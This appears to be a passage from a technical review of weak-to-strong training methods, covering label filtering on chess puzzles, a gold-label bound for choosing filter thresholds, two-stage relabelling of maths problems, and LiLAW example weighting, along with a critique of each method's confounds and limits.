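| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Same ratings as the filtered puzzles, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered puzzles, gold labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, gold labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

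Easier puzzles alone helped the two smaller students by almost 3 percentage points and made the two larger ones slightly worse. Difficulty therefore can't explain most of the filter's benefit for the larger students.

The paper describes the first control as matched for difficulty and purity (the share of correct labels). But the control's purity is similar to that of the unfiltered labels, while the filtered labels are 95% correct. The gap between this control and the filtered set could therefore come from more accurate labels or from something else about the chosen puzzles.

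The two rows with gold labels have the same label accuracy, so comparing them shows the effect of puzzle choice alone. Filtered puzzles raised the 14-billion-parameter student's score by 3.7 points and the smallest student's by 1.8 compared with random ones, but lowered the other two students' scores by about 1 point each. For those two, the filter probably helped by removing wrong labels. For the largest student, the choice of puzzles seems to have mattered too.

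Students trained on gold labels did slightly worse than those trained on weak labels on the filtered puzzles, although only 5% of the labels differed. According to a chess engine, many of the supervisor's "wrong" moves in this set were better than the official solutions. The scores also combine puzzles of all ratings, so they can't show whether students that trained on easier puzzles fell behind on the hardest ones.

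### Checking a filter with a small gold-labelled sample

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also suggest choosing the filter's threshold with a small set of gold labels from the target questions. If a fraction r of the n labels above some threshold is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

They choose the lowest threshold that keeps this limit under a target such as 10%. On the chess puzzles, this kept about 16% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. However, the guarantee applies only to a threshold fixed in advance. Correcting for the search over thousands of thresholds made the 10% target impossible to reach with 3,000 gold labels.

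The limit also doesn't keep the error rate low on hard questions, because it applies to all the kept labels together. Suppose a filter keeps 950 labels on easy questions, with 5% wrong, and 50 on hard questions, with 80% wrong. Fewer than 9% of the labels are wrong overall, but the student would still learn from 40 wrong labels on the 50 hard questions. Checking each difficulty bin separately would reveal the problem, but that again takes gold labels for hard questions, and many of them. Even with 100 labels above the threshold and none of them wrong, the formula gives a limit of about 11% at δ = 0.1.

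### Relabelling the questions that the filter removed

In a second set of experiments on maths problems, Shi and colleagues measured how a stricter filter affects the student's accuracy. They trained DeepSeek 67B on a 7-billion-parameter supervisor's solutions to MATH problems, keeping only the problems on which at least 30%, 40% or 50% of the supervisor's ten answers agreed. As the filter became stricter, the student's accuracy on 5,000 test problems fell from 20.0% to 17.6% and then to 16.8%. The labels became more accurate, but fewer and easier problems remained, and the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer problems from the effect of having easier ones.

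They then added a second stage, in which the first-stage student relabels the discarded problems in the same way and the researchers keep only the labels with enough agreement. The original strong model then trains from scratch on both sets. This brings the difficulty and topics of the training problems closer to the original mix. With the strictest first filter, the best second-stage student reached 20.5%, recovering all the performance lost to strict filtering.

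On GSM8K, accuracy rose only when the second filter was used. Adding only the student's consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, while adding all of its answers left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.2 points. Each of these differences is small for a test of 1,319 problems, but the filtered version did better at all four thresholds tested.

The second stage gives the student labels for problems that its supervisor couldn't solve reliably. It still discards the problems on which the student's answers disagree with each other, which are likely to be the hardest. If the student has copied a misconception from its supervisor, its consistent wrong answers would also pass the filter and return to the training data.

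### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Weighting avoids dropping any questions. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each example's weight during training, using the model's probability for the given label and its highest probability for any label. An example is easy if the model confidently predicts the given label, hard if it confidently predicts a different one, and moderate in between. The weight is the sum of three terms, one for each kind of example, and three adjustable numbers control the shape of these terms.

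These weights never fall to zero. Suppose the numbers for easy, moderate and hard are 3, 2 and 1. An example whose label gets a probability of 0.9 then has a weight of about 2.0. One whose label gets 0.05, while another answer gets 0.95, has a weight of about 1.7. The doubtful label still has 85% of the first label's influence, before accounting for its much larger loss.

Moturu and colleagues tested the method mainly on images. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6% when half the labels were wrong at random, but made no difference when no errors were added. The gains on medical images were usually a few percentage points, but reached 20 points on one dataset with half its labels wrong. They did not test the method on language models that learn from weaker ones.

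The method also does not reliably separate wrong labels from hard questions. The term for hard examples was high for many mislabelled images, but also for difficult images with correct labels. After each training step, the method adjusts its three numbers on a validation set, which may contain wrong labels too. If the supervisor labelled the training and validation sets, its misconceptions would appear in both, and the adjustment could favour weights that help the student learn those misconceptions. The supporting theory avoids this problem by assuming a single table of label-flip probabilities, as loss correction does.
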